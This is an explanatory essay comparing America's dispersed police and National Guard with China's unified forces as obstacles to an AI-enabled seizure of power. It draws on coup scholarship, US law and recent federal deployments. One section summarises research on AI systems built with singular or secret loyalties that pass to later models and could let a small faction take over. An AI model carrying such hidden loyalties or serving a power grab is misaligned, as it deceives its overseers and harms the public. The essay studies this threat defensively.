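# Dispersed American and unified Chinese security forces as checks on an AI-enabled seizure of power

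## What is a seizure of power, and why does the structure of a state's forces matter?

A seizure of power means taking or keeping control of a national government in a way that its constitution or governing rules do not allow. It can take one night or ten years. The small group attempting it (the faction) needs many other people to go along, such as soldiers who move when told, police who make arrests or stay in their stations, and officials who approve a false vote count. Capture means getting a body such as an army, police force or government office to act on a faction's orders, regardless of who legally commands it.

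Countries organise these bodies differently. The United States has some 18,000 police agencies, fifty governors who each have a National Guard, and state-run elections. China runs its police under one ministry and one party. Its People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force for unrest, guarding and emergencies, answers to the Central Military Commission, the party and state body, chaired by Xi Jinping, that also commands the army. The American arrangement is an example of dispersion, the division of police, troops and election offices among many bodies whose heads owe their jobs and budgets to different people. Americans have long seen dispersion as a protection. Advanced AI is a reason to re-examine that belief, because it could do work that plotters have always needed people to do.

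### Coups, self-coups and slow erosion

Scholars who count coups have often defined them differently. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) compared fourteen earlier studies and defined a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers, or other members of the state's elite, to remove the sitting chief executive. This definition, which has lasted, excludes popular uprisings, foreign invasions and plots that were never put into action, and it does not require bloodshed. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for seven days, a threshold Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 therefore failed. A recent coup succeeded in Niger in July 2023, when soldiers of the presidential guard moved against President Mohamed Bazoum and the army command declared its support the next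 day (Reuters, *Niger's army command declares support for military coup*, 2023).

A self-coup is a seizure of power by someone who already holds office lawfully and discards the limits on that office. Powell and Thyne removed 52 such events from their list because nobody was trying to unseat the leader. South Korea had one in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and soldiers tried to get into the National Assembly. All 190 members present, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law, and it was over within hours. John Chin and Joe Wright, who maintain a dataset of coups, discussed the case in Asia Times that month.

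Slow erosion is harder to date because no single step looks like a coup. An elected leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law to move power into the executive. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives Venezuela as the clearest case. It was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century and was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, treats self-coups as rapid and erosion as incremental and quasi-legal, but says that the two overlap, and finds 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. Chin and Wright count 46 since 1945, but include only those by democratically elected leaders. They exclude cases such as Evo Morales's extension of presidential term limits in Bolivia in 2017, because the courts approved it.

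According to Chin and Wright's figures, more than four in five self-coup attempts by elected leaders succeed, compared with about half of ordinary coup attempts. Some of that gap probably comes from timing, because an incumbent can wait for a good moment and drop the idea if none arrives, whereas a colonel who fears arrest may have to move early. Still, the incumbent has real advantages, chiefly that people are used to obeying orders from that office.

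The same arrangement of forces may stop one kind of seizure and not another. A county sheriff cannot stop a company of soldiers from entering a presidential palace, though several thousand sheriffs might be a large obstacle to them a week later. In a self-coup, the leader already holds the palace but must get other people to carry out visibly illegal orders. Chin and Wright list Donald Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 election as a self-coup attempt because he pressed local officials and Vice President Mike Pence to change the result. Such an effort depends on officials whom the president does not appoint. Erosion may never require an illegal order, because if a legislature has changed the law and a court has approved the change, a police chief who wants to follow the law has no grounds to refuse.

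### A centre worth taking

The strategist Edward Luttwak, who first published a manual on coups in 1968, set three preconditions for one. The first is that social and economic conditions limit political participation to a small part of the population (quoted in Hot Air's *Is Russia ripe for a coup?*, 2022). The other two appear in the revised edition, Luttwak (2016), *Coup d'État*. The state must be substantially independent, because a foreign power with troops in the country can reverse the result. It must also have a political centre or, if it has several, plotters must be able to identify them, and they must be political organisations rather than, say, hereditary chiefdoms that outsiders cannot join.

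The third precondition concerns the structure of the state. Luttwak's plotters take control of a country by seizing its main decision-making centre. When power lies elsewhere, the plan fails even if every step goes well. In the early 1960s, the Congo's central government had lost most of the provinces, so a successful coup in the capital would have won only a small fraction of the country. A faction that wanted all of it would have had to stage several more coups in the provincial capitals. In Nigeria, the ruler of the Northern Region, Ahmadu Bello, dominated the federation, so the young officers who rose in January 1966 had to spend as much effort on him and his capital as on the federal leadership. They killed both Bello and the prime minister but overextended themselves in the process, and the army's senior officer staged a counter-coup and took power himself.

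Luttwak applies the same test to the United States. He writes that a coup in Washington in 1800 "would have seized very little", because the federal government was then not much more than an agency through which the states handled foreign commerce and common defence. By 1900 federal powers had grown enough that a coup there could have secured considerable control over much of the country. He offers this as a judgement rather than a measurement, but the comparison is useful because the country was a federation in both years, and what changed was how much of American life ran through Washington. Similarly, he remarks that Russia's republics are autonomous under the constitution but have very little autonomy in practice. Besides the number of separate forces a country has, it therefore matters what those forces can do without the centre's money, information and orders, and whether they would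 do it.

### Officers who watch one another

A faction that has located the centre of power still needs people to seize it. In Luttwak's plan, the separate operations of a coup have to happen almost at once, which takes more people than a small circle of friends can provide. Usually only the state's own armed forces have enough. Forces outside the plot only need to stay out of it until the matter is settled. Delay is dangerous for the plotters because it gives the undecided time to choose and distant units time to arrive.

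A small fraction of an army can be enough to seize power. Time magazine's *How to Seize a Country*, an article on Luttwak's book, reports that 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 (5 percent) overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana, and that 3,500 from an army of 600,000 (about 0.6 percent) put Park Chung Hee in power in South Korea.

To see how so few can win, begin with the plotter's own calculation, which Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, write as an expected payoff:

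E(U) = p × B + (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance of removing the executive, B is the gain from success, and C is the (usually terrible) result of failure. A plotter acts if the expected payoff exceeds the value of the status quo. If success is worth 10, the status quo 0 and failure minus 90, p must exceed 0.9 to justify an attempt. Most of the causes of coups that scholars have proposed operate by changing p, and so does the structure of the armed forces. People trust dispersion because a plot that needs more commanders is less likely to recruit them all. If a plot needs ten commanders, and each would join with a probability of 0.9 when deciding alone, the chance of getting all ten is about 35 percent. With fifty commanders, it is about half of one percent.

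But commanders also have to consider what other officers will do. *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. It treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player's best move depends on what that player expects the others to do. Few officers want to fire on their own army, and fewer want to end up on the losing side. Officers are therefore safest on the side they expect the others to take, even if that means standing by a government they despise. Loyalty and defection are both stable outcomes, and an army can move from one to the other without anyone's opinion of the government changing.

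On this account, a plotter must change what officers expect of one another. Singh calls the method "making a fact." As a reviewer in Australian Outlook describes it, the plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already defected, which is why they try to seize the radio station. Davidson, explaining the book, describes another tactic, in which the leader gathers the top commanders, announces that all of them have agreed, and waits. If nobody objects, each commander has seen the others consent. A tenth of an army can beat the rest this way, as long as the rest do not know how many of them are loyal.

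In July 2023, Niger's army command behaved much as Singh would predict. It said it joined the presidential guard to avoid a deadly confrontation that could turn into a bloodbath, and did not cite approval of the guard's aims.

A second attempt in Niger, in August 2026, fits this account less well. Young soldiers, many of them from the front against jihadist insurgents, attacked the air base and the presidential district of the capital. They outnumbered the presidential guard sent against them but lost within about a day, according to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026). State television was off the air for little more than an hour, as Ehigiator (2026) reported in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup*. Singh's data would suggest a failure, since attempts by senior officers succeed more often than attempts from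 the lower ranks, and junior soldiers have trouble convincing others that they already control the army. But force also mattered. Several analysts credited the recapture of the base to Russian troops, who are thought to number only 200 to 300 in the country and who attacked from the ground and the air. Expectations about who will win matter a great deal while most units are waiting to see the outcome, but they matter less once some are willing to shoot.

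Singh finds that plotters who look in control tend to win, but this may also be because plotters with real support find it easier to look in control. Even so, Singh's account undermines the simple calculation for ten or fifty commanders, because multiplying the probabilities assumes that they choose independently, and commanders who watch one another do not. One convincing broadcast might bring over all fifty, or one public refusal might stop them.

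### What AI changes

Everything so far assumes that armies consist of people. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar drop that assumption in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. They consider AI systems that outperform the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking, and identify three ways such systems could reduce the number of people a plot needs.

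With singular loyalty, a leader openly has an AI workforce built to obey him or her, with no duty to the law or to an institution. This can begin without a plot. In one of the report's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace soldiers, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes follow the head of state. Each soldier replaced is one fewer person who might refuse. The leader also needs less cooperation after the seizure, because strikes and civil disobedience lose much of their force when machines can do the strikers' work.

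A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve someone other than its apparent owner. Human conspiracies grow by recruiting people, any of whom may talk. With secret loyalties, a chief executive could instead instruct an AI workforce to build the loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to later ones. An army could eventually buy drones that carried the loyalty, even though its commanders had never joined the conspiracy. The three researchers judged in 2025 that doing this to a prominent system without anyone noticing would be very difficult. They expect it to become much easier once AI does most of the work of AI research, since few human developers would be left to notice. They leave open whether detection methods will improve as fast.

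In the third route, exclusive access, a few people have AI systems far stronger than anyone else's and use them as planners, lawyers, propagandists, weapons engineers and hackers. Without these systems, they would have to recruit human specialists, any of whom might go to the press. This route does not require the government or the army to use AI, though with a large enough lead the group might break into the military's automated systems or design its own weapons. The route depends on that lead, and the Forethought report acknowledges that if many rival groups had equally capable systems, they could keep one another in check.

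Singh's logic still applies here, in an altered form. Davidson remarks in the interview that secret loyalty in a tenth of an automated force could be enough to seize power if the other nine tenths were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. A machine that does nothing when the law is unclear helps a plotter in the same way an undecided colonel does. Making military AI passive when in doubt would therefore make this kind of plot easier, even though it sounds like a safety measure.

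These arguments rely on scenarios because nobody has yet staged such a coup. All three routes require AI much more capable than any that existed when the report appeared, and both kinds of loyalty matter only where armies and governments delegate substantial work to AI.

### Three factions and a puzzle

The Forethought report names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters. Broadened slightly, these become three factions: a national leader's circle, security commanders, and people who control advanced AI systems. A leader's circle already gives lawful orders and would attempt a self-coup or slowly erode the limits on the leader's power. Commanders have troops but no right to rule, so they would attempt an ordinary coup. A company executive who seized power with a secretly loyal army would not be staging a coup by Powell and Thyne's definition,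 which requires perpetrators from inside the state, and this is one reason to use the broader term "seizure of power".

It is not obvious which structure better withstands these factions. Hot Air's *After Turkey, an American coup?*, a repost of a 2016 newspaper column, makes the familiar case for dispersion. It argues that the fifty states have their own governors, capitals and forces, that many would resist, and that a plan that won over all of them would amount to a revolution. The LessWrong forum post *the easiest pathway to control is through executive power* argues that American power is already highly centralised in the president, as China's is in its general secretary. On that view, these two people have the easiest route to permanent control through AI, and anyone else who wants power would naturally try to persuade or subvert them.

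Many separate bodies are harder to win over than one because more people can refuse or reveal the plot. But a small police department may have nobody responsible for detecting an attempt to capture it. A single hierarchy is a far more valuable target, and its leader knows this. The leader can spend heavily on monitoring commanders and may practise counterbalancing, which means keeping several armed bodies that can check one another. The question is whether many weakly guarded bodies are harder to capture than one strongly guarded body, and whether the answer changes when AI can replace the people inside them.

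## Who commands America's police, and what can Washington make them do?

The United States has no general national police force. Most people with the power to arrest work for a city, a county or a state. They belong to so many separate agencies that the Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics finds it hard to count them accurately. The Bureau's latest full census, *Census of State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies, 2018* (Gardner and Scott, 2022), counted 17,541 agencies with the equivalent of at least one full-time officer. They employed 788,000 full-time sworn officers, who have general powers of arrest. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Policing* (2021), a set of charts updated in May 2026, gives a figure of about 770,000 for 2024.

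The familiar figure of 18,000 agencies is rounded from earlier counts. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Census of State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies, 2000* gave "nearly 18,000", and Reaves (2011), in *Census of State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies, 2008*, counted 17,985. The total fell by 444 over the next decade, mostly because there were fewer local police departments. Goodison (2022), in *Local Police Departments Personnel, 2020*, gave a lower figure of about 14,700 by counting only general-purpose agencies, which excludes agencies such as campus and transit police.

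| Type of agency | Agencies, 2018 | Full-time sworn officers | Who usually chooses the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local police | 11,824 | 465,891 | Mayor, city manager or council |
| Sheriff's office | 3,051 | 192,380 | County voters |
| State police or highway patrol | 49 | 60,451 | Governor |
| Special jurisdiction (campuses, transit, parks) | 1,753 | 60,833 | The parent body, such as a university |
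| Constable or marshal | 647 | 4,221 | Varies, often local voters |
| Tribal police | 217 | 3,789 | Tribal government |

These agencies vary widely in size and are spread unevenly among the states. The New York Police Department has more than 30,000 officers, while 7,055 agencies, two in every five, have fewer than ten. Texas has 1,935 agencies and Hawaii has eight. The 80 agencies with at least 1,000 officers each employ 29 percent of the national total, and the 1,268 with 100 or more employ 64 percent. A faction that wanted most of the country's police would therefore need to win over around 1,300 agencies rather than 17,541, which is still far more commanders than any coup has had to recruit.

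### Who can dismiss a chief or a sheriff

A city police chief normally works for a mayor or city manager, who can dismiss the chief subject to the city's rules. Voters elect the sheriff in most states, so a sheriff may be independent of both the governor and the mayor of the county's largest city. The governor can usually dismiss the head of the state police at will. No federal official is in any of these chains of command. Landau, Wiseman and Wiseman (2020), in *Federalism for the Worst Case*, stress how unusual this is. Even in an emergency, the president and Congress can neither appoint nor remove state officials, and Congress's power of impeachment covers only federal ones. In India, by contrast, the central government can suspend a state's government and run the state itself when it judges that constitutional government there has failed.

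The states, however, have a great deal of power over their own cities and counties. Florida's governor can suspend an elected sheriff, as Ron DeSantis did in Broward County in 2019. Missouri's governor appoints most of the board that runs the Kansas City police. A president with a friendly governor may therefore get the cooperation of several hundred agencies at once, so for some purposes the number of independent commanders is closer to fifty than to 17,541.

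### The anti-commandeering rule

Washington cannot dismiss a sheriff, but until the 1990s it was less clear whether it could give sheriffs orders. In 1993 Congress passed the Brady Act, which required local law enforcement officers to run background checks on handgun buyers until a national system was ready. Two sheriffs, Jay Printz of Montana and Richard Mack of Arizona, sued. In *Printz v. United States* (1997) the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress could not impose this requirement. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that federal power would grow "immeasurably" if Washington could press the police of fifty states into its service "at no cost to itself".

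Under the anti-commandeering rule, Washington may not order state or local officials to carry out federal programs. The Supreme Court applied the rule to state legislatures in *New York v. United States* (1992), when it struck down a law that made states either regulate radioactive waste according to federal instructions or take ownership of it. The Court relied partly on the fact that the framers of the Constitution had considered having state officers carry out federal law, but chose instead to let Congress regulate individuals directly. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, the Court added that Congress may not forbid a state legislature to change its own laws.

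A president trying to seize power therefore has no authority to order state troopers to break up a protest, or a state prosecutor to charge an opposition leader. A trooper who receives such an order can lawfully ignore it. Police chiefs do not face the coordination problem that Singh describes among soldiers, because a chief who refuses is not a mutineer and does not need to know what the other chiefs will do.

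Critics of the rule object that the Constitution's text does not state it, and that it gets in the way when a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina calls for a single command. In his dissent in *Printz*, Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out that Germany and Switzerland have their regional governments carry out national law, and that this may protect those governments better because it leaves the central government without a large bureaucracy of its own. Landau and colleagues reply that the United States already has a large federal bureaucracy and lacks the other half of the German arrangement, in which the regions take part directly in national lawmaking, so dropping the rule would just give a would-be despot another tool. They more readily accept the objection about the Constitution's text. Because the rule's foundations are contested, a Supreme Court loyal to the president could narrow or abolish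 it without much difficulty. Even then, local officers would have many chances to carry out federal orders slowly or badly.

### Buying help that Washington cannot order

The rule forbids Washington from giving orders to local governments, but Congress can offer them money with conditions attached. Washington has long paid for police equipment, salaries and training this way, and a department that has built its budget around a grant may find it hard to give up.

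Joint task forces give Washington influence over local police through personnel as well as money. In the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces, for example, city detectives work beside federal agents under federal supervision, usually with federal powers, but remain employed by their home departments. A city can withdraw its officers, as San Francisco did in 2017 and Portland in 2019.

The largest current programme is named after section 287(g) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, which since 1996 has allowed Washington to lend immigration powers to state and local officers. The officers use these powers under the direction of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people who are in the country unlawfully. *Force Multiplied* (Silveira and Rose, 2026), a study for the immigration reform group FWD.us, describes the three kinds of agreement. Under two of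 them, local officers may question people already in local jails or serve them with immigration warrants before handing them to ICE. The third, the Task Force Model, lets officers make immigration arrests during ordinary work such as traffic stops. The government ended that model in 2012 after the Justice Department found racial profiling and other abuses by participating agencies in Arizona and North Carolina. President Trump revived it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

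The programme has grown rapidly since then. Before Trump returned, 135 agreements were in force (Kocher, *ICE's 287(g) Enforcement Program Reaches 1,000 Active Agreements Across 40 States*, 2025), and by 15 June 2026 ICE listed 1,959 in 39 states (*Delegation of Immigration Authority Section 287(g) INA*, 2026). Some agencies sign more than one. Voidly's *Custody & enforcement accountability* (2026) found 2,123 agreements among 1,804 agencies in ICE's file for July. Silveira and Rose count more than 1,850 agencies in the Task Force Model alone by 1 October. They estimate that ICE has deputised about 29,000 local officers, with a range of 26,000 to 33,000, compared with 11,600 deportation officers of its own.

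The 29,000 are less than 4 percent of the country's state and local officers, and because they do immigration work alongside their normal duties, they are not equivalent to 29,000 extra agents. But NPR's *Partnerships between ICE and local police surge, report finds* (2026) puts immigration arrests through 287(g) at more than 47,000 between January 2025 and August 2026, about half of them in Florida and Texas. In Wyoming, deputised officers made 77 percent of all immigration arrests in April 2026.

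Money explains part of this. LAist's *ICE agreements with local police explode under Trump* describes ICE's offer to reimburse each trained officer's salary, benefits and some overtime. ICE later added stipends of $60,000 a year for each deputised officer, and in the summer of 2026 the Justice Department offered $3 billion in grants to agencies that join. Silveira and Rose expect the programme to cost at least $1.8 billion a year from now on. That is little more than 1 percent of the $151.6 billion that state and local governments spent on police in 2023. It would hardly influence a large city but matters much more to a small town, and four in five Task Force agencies police places with fewer than 50,000 people. These small agencies deputise about half their officers on average. At that rate, a ten-officer department would deputise five and collect $300,000 a year in stipends.

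State law is the other part of the explanation. Congress did not require anyone to sign a 287(g) agreement, and under *Printz* it could not have. But ICE notes that several states, including Georgia and Florida, have passed or considered laws requiring their agencies to seek agreements, and according to NPR the governors of Florida and Texas have required local police to sign. A Florida police chief who wants to stay out can invoke the anti-commandeering rule against the federal government but not against the state. Nine other states had banned the agreements by February 2026, according to California Insider's *Blue States Terminate ICE Agreements Amid Pressure on Agency*.

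These agreements lend officers to Washington for a purpose that Congress approved, without giving it control of their agencies. A deputised trooper has no more duty than before to obey an unlawful order. But the training, payments and habits of cooperation give Washington a working relationship with a tenth of the country's police agencies. A faction inside the federal government would find that relationship useful, particularly in states whose governors already support the faction.

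### Washington's own officers

A president who cannot borrow enough local police can send federal ones. *Federal Law Enforcement Officers, 2023* (Lopez-Jauffret and Goodison, 2026) counted 133,798 full-time federal officers who could make arrests, carry firearms or both. Customs and Border Protection had 46,047 of them, the federal prisons 15,522, the FBI 14,146 and ICE 12,318. The count leaves out the armed forces, officers stationed abroad and a few secretive agencies.

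There is roughly one federal officer for every six state and local officers. Landau and colleagues put the federal force in 2008 at just over a tenth the size of the state and local one, but their state and local count includes clerks, jailers and other civilian staff. Counting only sworn state and local officers raises the share to about 16 percent, which weakens their point but does not overturn it.

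The 2023 census also predates ICE's rapid expansion. In September 2025, Defense One (2025) reported that ICE's deportation branch had around 6,000 officers. Silveira and Rose count 11,600 a year later, nearly twice as many. By September 2025, nearly 33,000 employees of other federal agencies were also helping ICE, including more than 5,000 from Customs and Border Protection, more than 4,000 from the office that processes visas and citizenship, and around 1,700 from the tax service. Many others came from the Justice Department, including the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the federal prisons. A president can thus quickly turn many federal agencies to a single task, but the anti-commandeering rule prevents a president from doing the same with local police.

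Budgets have grown faster than staff. A July 2025 act gave ICE about $75 billion to spend by 2029, compared with a regular budget of about $10 billion a year. Silveira and Rose put the extra money for ICE's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, at $261 billion across the special spending packages that Congress has passed on party-line votes. Much of it goes to border walls and detention centres rather than officers.

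The administration presents all this as ordinary law enforcement that earlier governments neglected. The executive order behind the 287(g) expansion is titled "Protecting the American People Against Invasion", and the department calls the programme a critical tool against crime and illegal immigration. Its spokesperson, Tricia McLaughlin, rejected claims that the agreements encourage racial profiling and praised local partners for enforcing the law "without fear, favor, or prejudice". This position has a strong legal basis. Immigration is a federal responsibility, Congress wrote the laws that ICE enforces, and it created 287(g) under a Democratic president, Bill Clinton. The disputes are mainly about how agents behave, whom they stop, and whether they may keep state investigators from examining their actions.

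### Dispersion as delay

Landau and colleagues argue that authoritarian leaders elsewhere have relied on controlling police, prosecutors, courts and election offices, and that in the United States most of these belong to the states. Someone who wants control of them all must gain it state by state, which gives an opposition time to regroup and leaves time for the president's party to lose an election. They concede that, even with federalism, a determined president with support in Congress would probably succeed in the end.

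In Venezuela, the Caracas metropolitan police, then the country's largest force, answered to a mayor who opposed President Hugo Chávez. After the attempted coup against him in 2002, Chávez began centralising the police. His government disbanded the Caracas force and created a national one, which later played an important part, alongside the National Guard, in repressing protest. An American president has no legal power to disband the Los Angeles police in this way. In Hungary, which lacked such obstacles, the Fidesz party rewrote the country's electoral laws and institutions very quickly after winning one election in 2010.

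Besides adding delay, state prosecutors give federal officers a reason to refuse illegal orders, because the president does not control these prosecutors. The president can pardon federal crimes but not state ones, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Gamble v. United States* (2019) that a state may try someone for conduct that the federal government has already prosecuted. State prosecutors and their staff numbered about 78,000 in 2007, compared with 11,392 people in the offices of federal prosecutors.

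The most serious objection is that undemocratic practices can take hold in individual states and spread from there, which is why the legal scholars Aziz Huq and Tom Ginsburg think federalism's overall effect is uncertain. For most of a century, Southern states used their control of police and elections to keep Black citizens from voting. Landau and colleagues accept that this history counts against federalism. But they reply to Huq and Ginsburg that undemocratic changes still come more slowly through the states than through a single national legislature, and may never reach states that the opposition governs.

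Delay does little to stop a coup that succeeds or fails in a day. It can help more against a gradual erosion of democracy, because two years of delay can include a congressional election, but it also gives a patient president two more years to find willing governors.

### Washington, D.C., August 2025

Two recent operations allow a partial test of this theory. Each put federal officers into a city whose elected leaders objected, though neither was an attempt to overthrow the constitutional order. The two cities had very different legal protection.

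The District of Columbia is not a state, so the anti-commandeering rule does not protect it. On 11 August 2025, Trump announced that he was taking over law enforcement there, citing "out-of-control" violent crime, though city and federal statistics showed crime falling. Just Security's *One Week of Trump’s DC Takeover Attempt*, a critical legal analysis, describes three tools: the District's National Guard (which the president always commands), at least 500 extra federal agents, and Section 740 of the Home Rule Act of 1973. Section 740 requires the mayor to provide the services of the city's police for federal purposes if the president finds that an emergency exists.

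Within days, local police and immigration officers were running joint checkpoints. On one Wednesday, 1,650 officers, more than 800 of them federal agents, took part in joint operations. A president could not have gotten this cooperation from Chicago's police without the city's consent.

The takeover still had limits, but they came from the wording of Congress's act rather than from federalism. The administration tried to replace the police chief with an official from the Drug Enforcement Administration. The city went to court, arguing that the act entitled the president to the police force's services but not to command of it. Under pressure from the judge, the two sides agreed that the chief would stay and the federal official would act as a liaison. The act also limited the takeover to 30 days unless Congress extended it. Trump suggested that he could get round this limit by declaring a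 national emergency, but his Justice Department conceded in court that he could not. Congress did not grant an extension, and the emergency power lapsed in September. By then Mayor Muriel Bowser had ordered the city to keep coordinating with federal forces, so much of the cooperation continued.

### Minneapolis, winter 2025–26

Federalism did not stop the federal immigration operation that began in Minneapolis in December 2025. Minnesota's governor and the city's mayor opposed it, and a city ordinance kept local police out of immigration enforcement. The administration used its own agents instead, about 3,000 at the peak, several times the number of police officers the city employed. In January 2026, federal agents shot and killed two American citizens, Renée Good and Alex Pretti.

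State and local bodies resisted in most of the ways open to them. They withheld police help, sued to stop the operation, and demanded evidence about the shootings after federal officials shut state investigators out. A federal judge declined to halt the operation. In *Federal power meets local resistance in Minneapolis*, Nicholas Jacobs, a political scientist at Colby College, argues that federalism worked as intended. In his view, it ensures that other governments can challenge, delay and publicise what Washington does, so that power cannot move "smoothly, silently or all at once", but it was never meant to block national authority.

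The administration began winding the operation down in February 2026 and moved its effort from places that refused to help to places that were willing. Felicity Rose of FWD.us told NPR that it had since traded "splashy urban surges" for highway stops under 287(g). It is hard to say how much of that change federalism caused. Public anger over the shootings might have produced it anyway, although city and state officials helped to keep the shootings in the news. Immigration arrests still reached their highest level of Trump's second term in the summer of 2026, partly because of local cooperation, according to News From The States' *Federal funds for local police enforcement accelerated Trump immigration crackdown* (2026).

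### Refusing and preventing

A state has a nearly absolute right to refuse to help federal officers, but very little right to obstruct them. Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and federal officers are generally immune from state prosecution for acts that federal law authorises and that they reasonably think necessary. A police chief who sent officers to block an ICE convoy would probably be committing a federal crime. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used his state's National Guard to keep Black students out of a Little Rock school, and President Eisenhower took control of the Guard and sent in the army. States can still prosecute federal officers who exceed their lawful authority, but only after the event, and the federal government can withhold evidence.

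Refusal still makes federal enforcement harder. When a county jail will not hand over prisoners, ICE has to find the same people at home or at work, which takes more officers for each arrest. The more a federal government wants to do, the more this matters. A faction that wanted to arrest one governor would need a few dozen loyal agents and no help from the local police. Holding down the country's large cities for months would take far more people. In 2023 ICE and Customs and Border Protection together had about 58,000 officers, enough for some nineteen operations the size of the one in Minneapolis, with nobody left at the borders or airports. To go further, a faction would need many more federal officers, the military, or local police willing to join in.

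## Who commands the National Guard, and when can a president take it?

A police chief may ignore an order from Washington, but a president can take command of a state's National Guard, which is called federalizing it. The Guard has about 430,000 members, most of them part-time soldiers with civilian jobs, and each state's Guard normally answers to the governor. It is the modern form of the state militias, which the Constitution lets Congress call out "to execute the Laws of the Union, suppress Insurrections and repel Invasions". Congress has passed much of this power on to the president. Governors are a serious obstacle to a faction in Washington only if it is hard for a president to federalize the Guard without good cause.

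### Three legal conditions

Guard members enlist both in their state's force and in a reserve of the U.S. Army or Air Force. Their legal status on a given day determines who commands them. Titles 32 and 10 of the federal code govern the two federally funded kinds of duty.

| Legal status | Typical work | Who commands | Who pays | May the troops police civilians? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State active duty | Floods, wildfires, local unrest | Governor | State | Yes, if state law allows |
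| Title 32 duty | Training, some domestic missions | Governor | Washington | Yes, if state law allows |
| Title 10 duty | Wars, overseas service, federalized missions at home | President | Washington | Only under an exception in federal law |

Under Title 32, the federal government can request a mission and pay for it, but the governor can refuse. Eleven states sent Guard members when Trump wanted more troops in the capital during the George Floyd protests in June 2020, while Virginia and New York were among those that declined. Under Title 10, the governor cannot refuse. In the 1980s, Minnesota's governor tried to keep the state's Guard units from training in Central America, and the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the state in *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990). The federal government also pays for most of the Guard's equipment and training, and the president may cut off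 that money if a state does not follow federal rules for its Guard.

Governors have no command over the regular military. Its roughly 1.3 million active-duty troops form a single national hierarchy that runs from the president through the secretary of defense to the senior commanders, so dispersion does not protect the country from this force. Officers must refuse clearly illegal orders, but they must presume that an order is lawful when its legality is merely doubtful. An officer who refuses also risks a court martial, so Singh's coordination problem applies in full.

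The main legal barrier to using the military against Americans is the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which makes it a crime to use the armed forces to "execute the laws" unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. The penalty is up to two years in prison. Soldiers may not normally make arrests, search houses or control crowds on behalf of civilian authorities. The threat of prison is a weak deterrent to a president, who oversees the federal prosecutors and can pardon anyone they convict. In practice the act matters because military lawyers advise commanders to follow it and because states can ask a judge to stop violations. It does not cover Guard troops under a governor's command, so a willing governor can lend the federal government soldiers who may lawfully act as police.

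### Four ways into an unwilling state

Suppose a president wants 3,000 troops in a state to deal with protests, and the governor refuses to call out the Guard.

The president could try to federalize that state's own Guard under section 12406 of Title 10, the law at issue in most of the recent cases. It applies when a foreign nation invades or threatens to invade, when there is a rebellion or a danger of one, or when the president is "unable with the regular forces" to enforce federal law. The president must issue the order through the governor, who has no veto, and Guard members who disobey face military discipline. The governor's real remedy is to sue, but until 2025 it was unclear how closely a court would look at the president's reasons.

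The Insurrection Act, a set of laws dating back to 1792 and 1807, gives a president much more power. One part lets a president send troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection. The other parts require no request and apply in three situations: when the president considers that obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, when violence or conspiracy obstructs federal law, and when violence or conspiracy deprives people of constitutional rights that the state cannot or will not protect. The president must first order the crowd to disperse, but needs no vote in Congress and faces no time limit. Both the Guard and regular troops may then do police work, because the Insurrection Act is an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act.

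Courts would find it harder to review a president's use of the Insurrection Act than a president's use of Section 12406. Section 12406 applies if the president "is" unable to execute the laws, which is a question of fact, but a key part of the Insurrection Act applies if the president "considers" that its conditions are met. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), which involved a militiaman who refused to report for duty in the War of 1812, the Supreme Court held that only the president could decide whether to call out the militia. A judge might still intervene if a president acted in obvious bad faith, or if troops violated people's rights after they arrived, but there is little case law on either point. Presidents have used the act about thirty times, most recently in 1992, when California's governor asked for help with riots in Los Angeles.

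The president could also ask a friendly governor in another state for troops. That governor may refuse, as Vermont's Republican governor, Phil Scott, did in August 2025 when the federal government asked for troops to send to Washington, D.C. If the governor agrees, the troops can stay on Title 32 duty, where the Posse Comitatus Act does not apply to them. But they remain one state's force, and most legal scholars who have considered the question think they may not operate in another state without its consent. Washington State passed a law in 2025 that forbids other states' troops to enter without its governor's permission. That law does not affect federalized troops, so a president who wants to send Texas troops into an unwilling state must federalize them first. To do that, the president must meet the conditions in section 12406 or the Insurrection Act, but the troops would come from a state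 that supports the mission.

Finally, the president could send regular soldiers or Marines without invoking either law. The executive branch has long claimed an inherent constitutional power to use the military to protect federal employees, buildings and functions. Governors cannot refuse these deployments. Troops sent this way may guard a courthouse, but the Posse Comitatus Act bars them from general police work, and a court can enforce that limit. The limit is hard to maintain in practice, because troops guarding a building or an immigration agent can end up clearing a crowd or helping with an arrest.

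### Los Angeles, June 2025

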